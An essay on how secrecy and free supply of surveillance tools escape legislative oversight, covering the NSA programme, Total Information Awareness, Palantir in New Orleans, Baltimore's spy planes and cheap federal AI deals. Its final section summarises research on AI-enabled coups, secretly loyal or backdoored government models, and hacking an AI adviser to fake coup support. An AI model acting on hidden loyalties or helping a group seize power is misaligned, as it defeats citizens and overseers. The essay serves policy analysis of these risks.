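The NSA needed telephone and internet companies because the messages passed through their networks. NSA staff chose the telephone numbers and email addresses to monitor, and private companies carried out the collection, according to The Week's *3008 Selectors*, which summarises a draft report by the NSA's inspector general leaked in 2013. The draft refers to the companies by letters. According to passages quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), Company A provided email content as early as October 2001 and Company B from early 2002.

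The first letters to the companies stated that the President had authorised the request under the Constitution and that the Attorney General had agreed it was legal. But the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, had certified the order on the same day he first heard of the programme. The Justice Department did not write a legal opinion on the programme itself until 2 November, after Company A had begun cooperating, and that opinion was secret. An AI company with a "lawful use" clause in its contract could end up relying on a similar assurance of legality.

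One telephone company, Qwest, may have refused. Its former head, Joseph Nacchio, claimed that the government withdrew opportunities for valuable contracts after Qwest declined to join an NSA programme that it thought might be illegal. He did not identify the programme, and he had a strong interest in making the claim because he was appealing against a conviction for insider trading at the time.

### A legal opinion that hardly anyone could read

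John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinion alone. The White House decided who could know about the programme and never cleared Yoo's supervisor. Yoo acknowledged that the order was "in tension with FISA", but argued that Congress could not restrict the President's power to conduct searches that protect national security.

Yoo left in May 2003, and his successor on the programme, Patrick Philbin, soon found a serious omission in Yoo's legal analysis. Yoo had assumed that FISA did not expressly cover wartime, but one of its provisions allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. The Justice Department's inspector general later called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer, and concluded that the analysis was at least factually flawed. A colleague might have caught the omission in 2001 by checking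 the analysis against FISA.

Few other people were in a position to object. The inspectors general give the dates on which the main groups learned of the programme.

| Who heard | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the two intelligence committees | From 25 October 2001 | Ask questions and object in private |
| Presiding judge of the surveillance court | From 31 January 2002 | Keep the programme's findings out of warrant applications |
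| The NSA's inspector general | From August 2002 | Read the agency's records and report mistakes |
| Senior Justice Department officials | Three at first, a few more from mid-2003 | Refuse to certify the order, or resign |
| Party leaders in both chambers of Congress | By 10 March 2004 | Ask questions and object in private |

The judge and the NSA's inspector general used the limited powers they had. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who began presiding over the court in May 2002, made the Justice Department remove information obtained through the programme from its warrant applications. The NSA's inspector general carried out ten reviews and three investigations. He found errors, such as numbers still under surveillance after analysts had dropped them, but no intentional misuse.

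### Ten legislators and a handwritten letter

Hayden first briefed four legislators, the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Eight congressional leaders attended a White House meeting in March 2004, two of whom had also been at the first briefing. The inspectors general therefore name ten members of Congress who had heard about the programme by then. They also count 49 briefings for members and staff up to January 2007, but that period includes the year after the press exposed the programme.

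The Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006 that the programme looked more like intelligence collection than covert action, which would put it outside the Gang of Eight rule. The service found no other specific rule allowing such narrow briefings, only a general allowance for protecting sources and methods.

Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. After a briefing on 17 July, he wrote to Cheney by hand. In the letter, quoted in emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010), he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his own staff or lawyers, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate much less endorse these activities". According to Talking Points Memo, he could not discuss the programme even with other senators on his committee.

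If an official had assured Rockefeller that the NSA looked only at numbers linked to terrorists, an engineer on his staff could have told him to ask how many other people's records the agency had to collect first. A lawyer could have compared the programme with FISA, as Philbin was about to do inside the Justice Department. Without advice from either, Rockefeller had to rely on the officials he was supposed to oversee.

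In a passage published by Daily Kos (2005), Rockefeller also wrote that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness. The Senate was then moving to end that project's funding, but he could not tell other senators that the NSA already had a programme that struck him as similar.

Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter and released it in December 2005. EFF quotes the journalist James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

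Supporters of the programme thought Rockefeller was misrepresenting his record. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, told The Washington Times (2005) that he could not recall Rockefeller objecting at their many joint briefings and had often heard him express support. He added that Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with the other members who knew about the programme. In The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, Cheney says Rockefeller wrote the letter to protect himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* reports Rockefeller's answer that he had voiced his concerns from the first day.

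The letter proves that Rockefeller expressed doubts in 2003, but not what he said at later briefings. Roberts had a point about the other members. If the congressional leaders had agreed among themselves, they could have pressed Bush to change the programme or tried to restrict its funding. But they would have had to ask hundreds of colleagues to vote for a restriction without telling them what it was for.

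### The revolt of March 2004

By late 2003 Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, doubted that the programme could continue in its existing form. It took them until January to persuade the White House to let the deputy attorney general, James Comey, learn about it. In early March all three concluded that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe what the NSA was collecting, and that parts of the programme had no legal support. The current authorisation was due to expire on 11 March.

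Ashcroft agreed with them, but then fell seriously ill, which made Comey acting attorney general. On 9 March Cheney warned Comey that refusing to give way would put thousands of lives at risk. The next afternoon Cheney and other officials told the eight congressional leaders about the impasse. They invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders could not question the lawyers who thought parts of the programme illegal. According to Gonzales, the leaders' consensus was that the programme should continue. Three of the Democrats present, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, later denied there was any such consensus.

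That evening Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to see Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey, who got there first, later testified that Ashcroft stated his objections strongly, then said that his view did not matter because Comey was the attorney general. Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's signature in place of the Justice Department's.

Comey, Goldsmith and other officials considered resigning. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, drafted a letter withdrawing the bureau from the programme and saying he might have to resign. On 12 March Bush met Comey and Mueller separately. Comey got the impression that Bush's staff had not fully told the president about the legal problems. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey to fix them, and signed changes to the order on 19 March and 2 April.

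Unlike the legislators, these officials had read the opinions and could compare them with the NSA's actual work. They could also resign, and Bush would have found several senior resignations hard to explain in an election year. Their power was political, though. Goldsmith himself advised Comey that the President's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch, so Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating.

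### Exposure, and immunity for the companies

The New York Times revealed the programme on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year. Bush confirmed the next day that the NSA was intercepting international communications of people linked to al-Qaeda, but he did not mention the bulk collection of records. USA Today reported the collection of telephone records in May 2006, and the surveillance court approved the collection less than two weeks later. Officials had prepared the application to the court partly because they expected the article.

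Even committee chairmen had trouble getting answers. In June 2006 the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Vice President Cheney "to establish a public record" of his complaint that the administration was disregarding both the courts and Congress.

Exposure also prompted more careful study of the programme's value. FBI agents had followed up large numbers of tips from the NSA. In early 2006 the FBI examined a sample of those from 2001 to 2005 and found that 1.2% had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. A second study, of tips from August 2004 to January 2006, found none that had done so. Mueller still considered the programme useful and said he would not judge it by its percentage of hits. Hayden said it would almost certainly have located two of the September 2001 hijackers. The studies may have missed some of the programme's value,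 because agencies usually combined its information with information from other sources.

Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, warned that the damages could bankrupt them. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required judges to dismiss such a case if the Attorney General certified that certain conditions applied. One was that the company had received a written request stating that the President had authorised the activity and that officials had determined that it was lawful, even if their determination was wrong. The letters sent in 2001 contained much the same assurance, and a federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009.

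The argument for immunity was reasonable, since the companies had acted on official assurances after a terrorist attack and could hardly defend themselves in court without revealing secrets. But the lawsuits might have forced an independent ruling on whether the programme was legal. Immunity also gives companies less reason to question similar letters in future. The same act ordered the inspectors general to write their report, which gave Congress a detailed history of the programme but no judgment against anyone.

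Defenders can also say that much of the work continued lawfully. Between July 2004 and January 2007 the government moved the programme under court orders in stages, and in 2007 and 2008 Congress gave it wider surveillance powers than Bush had claimed. The court also imposed controls, requiring the NSA to log each search of its internet records and to report breaches. In January 2009 the court learned that the agency had been checking telephone records every day against a list of numbers, most of which did not meet the agreed standard of suspicion. It then barred the agency from searching those records without its permission, except in emergencies.

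### Total Information Awareness

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness (TIA) after the September 2001 attacks. It aimed to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and Americans' personal records for suspicious patterns. For example, a traveller's flight bookings, purchases and visa application might look worrying only when combined. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, ran the office in charge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, DARPA had $137.5 million in 2003 for research that could feed into the system, and another $10 million to combine the results in a prototype.

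Unlike the NSA's programme, TIA was public, so Congress could debate it. In February 2003 Congress threatened to cut off funding unless the administration submitted a detailed report within 90 days. The Defense Department submitted its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) in May, and changed "Total" in the project's name to "Terrorism". In September Congress banned all spending on TIA. Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition, said that it "is no more", according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

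Section 8131, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" from the ban. Only a classified annex described these tools. The rest of the section, reproduced by the legal research site beSpacific, allowed agencies to deploy them only for lawful military operations abroad, or for lawful foreign intelligence work that was wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens.

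Congress drafted its ban on Total Information Awareness to cover more than the programme's name and office. The ban also applied to any successor programme in any department, including the individual components that DARPA had developed. Without the law's exception, another agency could not lawfully have adopted the tools under new names. The result was still fairly close to the common description, that Congress banned a name and an office while the work went on elsewhere.

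The exception was also partly public. Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* reported at the time that the bill would close Poindexter's old office but that some of its software appeared to be moving to other agencies for foreign intelligence. Which tools had moved, and where, remained secret. At a public hearing on 2 February 2006, Wyden asked whether intelligence agencies had taken over parts of TIA. According to SourceWatch's *Topsail*, the Director of National Intelligence said he did not know, and Hayden asked to answer in closed session.

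Three weeks later the journalist Shane Harris gave a detailed answer in National Journal (2006). His article, *TIA Lives On*, relied on documents and on sources who declined to be named because the programmes were classified. It reported that two of the main components had gone to a research unit at NSA headquarters. These were the prototype that tied the various tools together and Genoa II, which helped analysts to anticipate attacks. Schneier (2006), in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, gives their new names as "Basketball" and "Topsail". The ban and its exception are on the public record, but the evidence for where the components went and what they were renamed comes mainly from Harris's reporting.

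If his account is right, the transfer may still have been legal, because Congress had written the exception and paid for the work. The surveillance programme escaped scrutiny because officials told too few people, and those people could not get advice or warn their colleagues. Congress debated TIA in public and passed a binding law that closed its office, but the classified annex allowed work on some of its tools to continue. According to *TIA Lives On*, the privacy technology that DARPA had built into the prototype may not have survived the transfer.

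None of these accounts establishes whether the NSA used Basketball or Topsail on the calls and records it collected under Bush's order. Using them on Americans' calls or records inside the United States would probably have broken the limits in section 8131.

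## Free and donor-funded access to new tools

Congress could shut down Total Information Awareness because the project needed funding from Congress. When a company or donor provides a tool for free, a legislature has no funding to vote on. In New Orleans and Baltimore, police used new surveillance tools before most of the cities' elected leaders had heard of them. Since 2025, AI companies have offered their models to United States federal agencies for a dollar or less.

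### Palantir's software in New Orleans

Palantir is a data-analysis company that started with money from the CIA's venture capital firm. In 2012 it approached New Orleans through James Carville, a Democratic strategist and paid adviser to the company. On 23 February Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave the city free use of Palantir's software, according to Type Investigations (2018). Licences and support for the company's police software can cost millions of dollars a year. The gift was part of NOLA For Life, the mayor's anti-violence programme, and it never went through public procurement because it counted as philanthropy.

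The software linked records that the police had kept in separate databases. An analyst could enter a nickname, a phone number or part of a number plate and see the people, cars, weapons and addresses connected to it. The records included case files, ballistics, probation data, calls from jail and social media posts. They also included the cards on which officers noted their encounters with residents, even when they arrested nobody. Officers filled in more than 70,000 of these cards in 2011 and 2012.

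Analysts ran this search on every shooting victim from 2011 to 2013 and listed about 3,900 people at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The city called some of them to meetings where officials offered help with jobs and education and threatened prosecution if they reoffended. Of the 308 people who attended by March 2017, nine completed paid work experience and 50 were later detained. Murders fell for about two years, but an academic evaluation found that the targeted neighbourhoods had no statistically significant decline coinciding with the start of the programme.

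Only the mayor's office, the city attorney and the police department appear to have known about Palantir's work. The council's president, Jason Williams, and the chair of its criminal justice committee, Susan Guidry, first heard of it from the reporter. So did two academics who had helped design a gang database that fed the software. In one gang member's trial, the government handed over more than 60,000 pages of evidence. A source familiar with the case said none mentioned Palantir, so the defence could not question how the software had been used.

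Carville praised the project on a California radio station in 2014, and Palantir described it in a report on its charitable work in 2015. But the company left the forecasts about individuals out of its public presentations.

Williams said the council had missed the project because it was not in any budget the council approved. A budget line would have alerted members, but they could not have vetoed the project, because the New Orleans council does not approve police contracts even when the city pays. Paid contracts can also be kept secret. New York's city comptroller kept a police contract with Palantir confidential for security reasons, and it never went to the city council.

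In return, New Orleans gave Palantir free access to city data, including non-criminal records, to train its forecasting software. The company later cited its results in New Orleans when trying to sell a $3 million package to Chicago's police. A council might reasonably want to vote on handing over residents' data, whatever the software costs. Two weeks after the article appeared, Landrieu's office said it would not renew the agreement.

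### Planes over Baltimore

In 2016 the company Persistent Surveillance Systems photographed Baltimore from the air for the city's police. Its founder, Ross McNutt, had developed the technology as an Air Force engineer to follow insurgents in Iraq. Fortune (2016) reported that the Texan philanthropists Laura and John Arnold gave the police $120,000 through the private Baltimore Community Foundation. The police therefore did not have to ask the city for the money, and the city's elected leaders did not at first know about the flights. McNutt told The Outline that his company was not allowed to say what it was doing.

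Bloomberg Businessweek exposed the programme that August. The police had kept such poor records that nobody could properly study whether it worked. According to the Pulitzer Center, the footage may or may not have helped close one of the roughly 100 murder cases from the period of the flights.

The secrecy had prevented a public argument, which began once the program was exposed. The council's public safety committee held a hearing in October 2018, and the ACLU of Maryland opposed any new flights in its *Testimony for the Baltimore City Council, Public Safety Committee* (2018). McNutt held 58 community meetings in two years, and some residents wanted the planes back because of the murder rate. Axios' *Baltimore wrestles with aerial surveillance* (2019) quotes one who called giving up privacy to save lives a "no brainer". The new mayor, Jack Young, was not interested at the time.

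The city reversed its position the next year. On 1 April 2020 its Board of Estimates, a small spending board that includes the mayor and the council president, approved a public trial of up to six months, with at least 40 hours of flights a week (World Socialist Web Site, 2020). The full council did not vote on it. The Arnolds' organisation, Arnold Ventures, again paid for it.

This time local activists could sue before the planes took off. The city ended the contract in February 2021, a month before an appeal hearing, and a lawyer for the police said they would destroy most of the data. An ACLU lawyer told Cities Today that the city was trying to "duck accountability" by dropping the programme so late.

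The federal appeals court for the region ruled against the city anyway in June 2021, by eight votes to seven. The photographs showed each person as little more than a dot, but police could follow the dots for days and use other information to identify the people. The majority held that looking through such a record of a whole city's movements was a search, and that it violated the Fourth Amendment without a warrant. The dissenters thought the majority had exaggerated what the images revealed and had taken a promising tool from a city with a very high murder rate.

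The decision was based on privacy, so it would also have applied if taxpayers had paid for the planes. It does not stop a donor from funding another tool without the council's knowledge.

### Laws that apply even when the tool is free

Some cities have since required council approval for surveillance technology even when they spend no money on it. Type Investigations mentions Seattle and Oakland among the cities that had passed laws on oversight of data and surveillance. Under Oakland's 2018 ordinance, city staff need the council's approval before they accept a donation for surveillance technology, acquire such technology for free, or agree to use technology that somebody else owns. The last provision matters for cases like Baltimore's, where the city never owned the planes. If New Orleans had had the same law in 2012, the mayor would have had to explain Palantir's software to the council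 before the police could use it.

Police have not always obeyed such rules. New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020, then in 2022 allowed facial recognition for violent crimes, provided the police reported its use to the council. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that for about two years officers had received live facial-recognition alerts from cameras run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit. The police had left the resulting arrests out of their reports to the council. As in 2012, an outside group supplied the technology, so it would not have appeared among the city's purchases. The police chief suspended the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

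San Francisco requires its Board of Supervisors to approve surveillance technology, and in 2019 it barred city departments from using facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked other forces to run at least five facial-recognition searches for them. These cases show that officers can break or sidestep a strong law, but not how often they do. Reporters found these searches, and a department that borrows a tool without reporting it will look the same in the board's records as one that never borrowed any.

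### The federal rule on voluntary services

An older law, section 1342 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, bars federal officials from accepting "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. It is part of the Antideficiency Act, which Congress passed in the 19th century because officials kept signing contracts without money to pay for them. A supposed volunteer could later demand payment that Congress had never approved.

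The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reads the rule as allowing agencies to accept "gratuitous" services, which it distinguishes from voluntary ones. For a service to be gratuitous, the supplier must agree in writing, before starting, that it expects no payment and gives up any future claim to it. In *Department of the Treasury* (2014), GAO found that the Treasury had broken the law by using four unpaid people for substantive work, such as daily briefings on European markets, without written agreements. The Treasury said all four had waived payment orally.

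An agency can also sign a "no-cost contract", under which neither side expects the government to pay. GAO has said it would find it hard to treat these contracts differently when they cover an agency's central tasks rather than its other activities. In a 2003 decision about property brokers, GAO added that free services do not break the rule against topping up an agency's budget from outside, because the agency receives no money. Agencies normally have to hand cash gifts to the Treasury, a rule the Iran-Contra committees cited against officials who controlled donations for the Contras.

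Suppose an AI company lends an agency a frontier model for a year. If the loan comes with a proper waiver, the agency complies with section 1342, which doesn't require it to tell Congress. The agency breaks the law if the waiver is missing, and must then report the violation to Congress. Congress is therefore more likely to hear about a badly documented gift than a well documented one. The rule protects Congress from unexpected charges, but it doesn't give Congress a say over what agencies can do with free tools. It also covers only the federal government and the District of Columbia, so it never applied to New Orleans or Baltimore.

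Microsoft has used these exceptions. After a White House meeting in 2021, it promised the government $150 million in cybersecurity services. According to ProPublica, it provided consultants under gratuitous services agreements and gave existing customers a "100% discount" on upgraded software for up to a year. When the free period ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies began to pay for the upgrades. Former salespeople told ProPublica that Microsoft had planned this, expecting agencies to find it too expensive to switch. Microsoft said its only aim was to answer an urgent government request for better security, and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers.

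Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wants more such gifts. On a podcast in 2025 he described a "gratis" vendor who could skip the normal process for suppliers and would not have to sign a conflict-of-interest form. In its 2014 decision, however, GAO told agencies to avoid conflicts of interest when they accept free services.

### Frontier models for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Within a week it had a similar deal for Anthropic's Claude that covered all three branches of government, so Congress could take up the same offer as the agencies it oversees (GSA, 2025). The table combines the original terms with those in GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November 2026.

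| Product | Price in 2025 | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 per organisation | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google's Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

These offers were public, and at least one did not include the company's best models. The terms published by Carahsoft, the reseller for the Claude deal, limited it to Anthropic's smaller Haiku and Sonnet models and to civilian departments, Congress and the courts. The offers are relevant here because spending this low is unlikely to prompt a hearing by an appropriations committee. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes a GSA official who said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which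 made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. At a dollar each, 120 orders would cost $120.

GSA said the cheap deals let agencies try AI tools "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". That is sensible, because an agency that has tested a model knows better what to buy. But officials also use a lengthy acquisition to compare rival products, justify the cost and write down what they need the tool for. GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings. If GSA measured those savings against normal prices, agencies received services they might otherwise have had to ask Congress to fund, although they would surely have ordered less at full price.

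Ask Sage, a small competitor that sells AI tools to the government, protested the deals to GAO within days of the announcements. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that nobody knew what would happen after the first year. The company argued that the price would lock agencies in and undermine later competition.

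In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO dismissed the Claude protest that December without deciding whether the price was proper. GSA had added the $1 offer by changing the price list in Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO does not normally review contract changes. It can make an exception if a change goes beyond the original contract's scope, but only a potential bidder for the contract may ask for that, and Ask Sage did not qualify because it was one of Carahsoft's suppliers. GAO dismissed the matching protest over ChatGPT on the same day.

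### When the bill arrives

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement replacing the $1 offer. Agencies now pay for the tokens (small pieces of text) that a model reads and writes, at a 40% discount and with no minimum spend, according to Business Today (2026). State and local governments can also use the agreement. OpenAI had moved to a similar arrangement at the start of the month.

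Budget reviewers can oversee an agency's AI use more easily when the agency pays by usage. Under the $1 offer, an agency paid the same whether ten people used Claude or ten thousand. Under the new offer, an agency whose use would cost $1 million at list price pays $600,000 from its budget. The bills also show how much each agency uses the model, but not what it uses the model for. An appropriations committee could ask for the figures and question an office whose use had suddenly tripled.

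The committee might still not notice, because there is no minimum spend and an agency can start small and pay out of its general technology budget. Secret work is harder to hide this way, because an intelligence agency that got a model for free would still need chips to run it, and Congress has to approve large new spending on chips.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, argues that staff become attached to a tool while it is cheap, and agencies lose their bargaining power before they negotiate the real price. She said at a webinar reported on by FedScoop that she would weep if she lost her own Claude account and the projects in it. A committee that first sees a large bill in the second year has to decide whether to take away a tool that thousands of officials use every day. If it refuses the money, some of them might keep using the tool without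 permission. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they already used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

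## The argument that exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Even a free tool needs people to use it. Police analysts ran Palantir's software in New Orleans, and any of them could have refused or called a reporter. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check on power. They wrote the report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

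1. Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate. These people can refuse, resign or warn others.
2. AI will at some point outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. It will also control robots that do physical work.
3. A leader could then replace the people who might refuse with AI systems that obey.
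4. One person or a small group could control such AI while nobody else had anything comparable.
5. That group could therefore seize power without the cooperation that earlier plotters needed, even in an established democracy.

The conclusion is conditional on AI becoming much more capable, since Davidson and colleagues wrote that the AI of April 2025 was far too weak to help a small group seize power. They make no claim about how many leaders would try. They cite company heads who expect such AI within years, but also a 2023 survey of researchers whose median forecast was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

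Proponents of this argument support the idea of a replacement workforce with a calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute, projects that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The calculation assumes that AI becomes as efficient as a brain, in which case the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker.

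### Three risk factors

One risk factor is AI openly loyal to an office-holder. Suppose an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. A human soldier might refuse an illegal order that the robots would carry out.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until the armed forces were using systems loyal to him.

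The remaining factor is exclusive access, an extreme form of privileged access in which a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. It makes both kinds of loyalty easier to achieve. A president could ask a superior model how to overcome a legislature's resistance to loyal robots. A company chief could use such a model to hide a loyalty so well that auditors with weaker models would miss it.

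Exclusive access alone may not be enough to seize power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 AXRP podcast interview, Davidson says the obvious way to use it would be to get loyal AI into important institutions. He finds it much less clear that anyone could stage a coup without this step, because they would have to rely on more speculative feats, such as secretly building a drone army in automated factories.

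### A president, an official and a company chief

In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a government takes over AI development on security grounds, and only the President and a few senior officials can use the best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes the President, he hacks the military's robots, disables some, uses the others to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

Davidson told AXRP that a president might not need the hacking, because he could insist that military robots obey their commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. This route doesn't require a secret model or a lead over anyone, so rules about access to models would not block it. Congress would have a better chance of stopping it when the Pentagon asked for money to buy the robots.

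An agency official has less authority but may hold a clearance that others lack. In another scenario in the report, a few officers have sole use of the most advanced cyber tools. They break into an AI adviser that most of the military relies on and use it to tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. The plan depends on most officers consulting the same system, so it would be harder to carry out in a military that used models from several suppliers, as the Pentagon now plans to do on its classified networks.

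The head of an AI company gets exclusive access by default. But he has no legal authority over the army, so he would have to hide the AI systems' loyalty to him or build his own force. In the report's scenario, a company automates its entire workforce and builds factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its head orders the robots to make thousands of small drones, which attack key officials.

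Davidson sees serious technical obstacles to the hidden route. Staff and customers might notice odd behaviour, and someone could run a new test on a saved copy of the model five years later. Military equipment also runs on many specialised systems, and a company's general model would have to corrupt their designs without contractors noticing. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. Manufacturers have needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and governments buy from several firms. But autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI company might design most of the weapons.

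### How large and lasting a lead would have to be

Current leads are far too small to provide the exclusive access that the argument requires. The America First Policy Institute put internal models about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, and Epoch estimated that year that open models trailed the frontier by about four months. An opposition party or a newspaper could therefore download a model nearly as good as the one a plotter was using.

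Davidson and colleagues expect a lead to matter more once AI can do AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month head start would equal 40 months of progress at the old speed. They suggest one project's AI could then do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But rivals would speed up too once they automated their own research, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could hold the leader back.

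The lead would also have to last until the plotter could use it. A few weeks might be enough to break into a computer network, but not to equip an army with robots. A hidden loyalty could outlast the lead that made it possible, though auditors would then have more time and better tools to find it.

Open models don't remove every advantage, because few of their users could afford to run thousands of copies at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Davidson and colleagues warn that power could stay concentrated if everyone had the model but only a few had the computers to get the most from it.

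### Whether participants refuse or leak

The older cases only partly support the claim that participants leak. Fundraisers, pilots and CIA officers worked on the Iran-Contra operations for about two years, and the exposure began when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a plane. The NSA's warrantless surveillance ran for four years before a newspaper revealed it. Insiders helped expose Unit 8200's archive of phone calls, but only after about three years. Schemes that nobody exposed are missing from the record, so even these cases probably make leaks look more common than they are.

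But many of these participants thought their work was lawful or necessary, and people would find a coup harder to justify to themselves. On the AXRP podcast, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a company could hardly ask its whole staff to keep a coup quiet, and Davidson agreed that such a request would backfire.

The cases are better evidence that refusal matters. In March 2004 President Bush changed the surveillance programme after senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI considered resigning. If AI systems had been doing those officials' jobs, he might not have had to worry about resignations.

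AI can refuse orders too, if its developer trains it to. Claude's refusals were part of the reason a court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic as a supplier. AI systems can also leave fuller records than people do. Oliver North, who shredded his papers, could not have shredded logs held by an independent body. Replacing staff with AI might therefore leave some checks in place, depending largely on who trained the systems and who kept the logs.

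### How many people a coup would still need

Coup plotters have often succeeded with the support of only a small part of the army. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups in terms of what soldiers expect to happen. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting each other. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that they have won and rely on nobody contradicting them. If a tenth of the army acts and the rest believes the announcement, the coup can succeed.

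Most soldiers only have to stand aside for a coup to succeed, which weakens the premise that plotters need many people to cooperate. For the same reason, an AI-enabled coup would not require control of every robot. Davidson thinks controlling 10% of them could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Davidson and colleagues, but they have been rare in established democracies. American soldiers expect one another to obey the Constitution, so a radio announcement of a coup would probably not convince them. AI would change this only after replacing a substantial part of the military.

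Keeping power takes more people than seizing it. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government after much of society turned against them. A ruler with obedient robot soldiers would still need people to run power stations, ports and hospitals, and to repair the data centres the robots depended on. The report predicts that robots will eventually take over this work. It cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1, but says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

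An elected leader could avoid much of this difficulty by removing checks gradually, as Davidson says happened in Venezuela. Governments often have legal powers they use sparingly because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a tax agency could examine every donor to the opposition while leaving the leader's donors alone. This would not require robots, a secret model or AI that surpasses the best experts. It is a more believable danger in the near term than a drone army, but it depends less on exclusive access.

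### Hidden loyalties in government AI

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine how someone could corrupt the models that governments use. They distinguish three kinds of tampering:

- **Systematic bias.** The model favours a political position, such as that of the Chinese Communist Party. Testers can usually find this by asking many political questions.
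- **A backdoor.** The model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. A drone might work in every test but fail to fire at vehicles with a certain marking.
- **A sophisticated secret loyalty.** The model looks for ways to advance someone's interests in any situation and hides what it is doing.

Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence and independence for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but might acquire them soon. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines the term more broadly to include any undisclosed favouring of a particular person or state. Researchers can already create simple examples of this that testers miss if they can only question the model. The paper also mentions a publicly deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. Although that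 model was not plotting anything, an official who used it to prepare a briefing could have passed on those views without knowing their source.

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and company insiders moderately likely ones. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. These cases show that executives can hide fraud, but not that they would try to seize power.

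The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* focuses on the risk from the government itself. All the bodies in a position to test government models, including the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to a developer, but much less to look for loyalty to the President they serve. The executive also awards contracts, grants export licences for chips and enforces competition law, so a company might shape a model to please officials without being asked.

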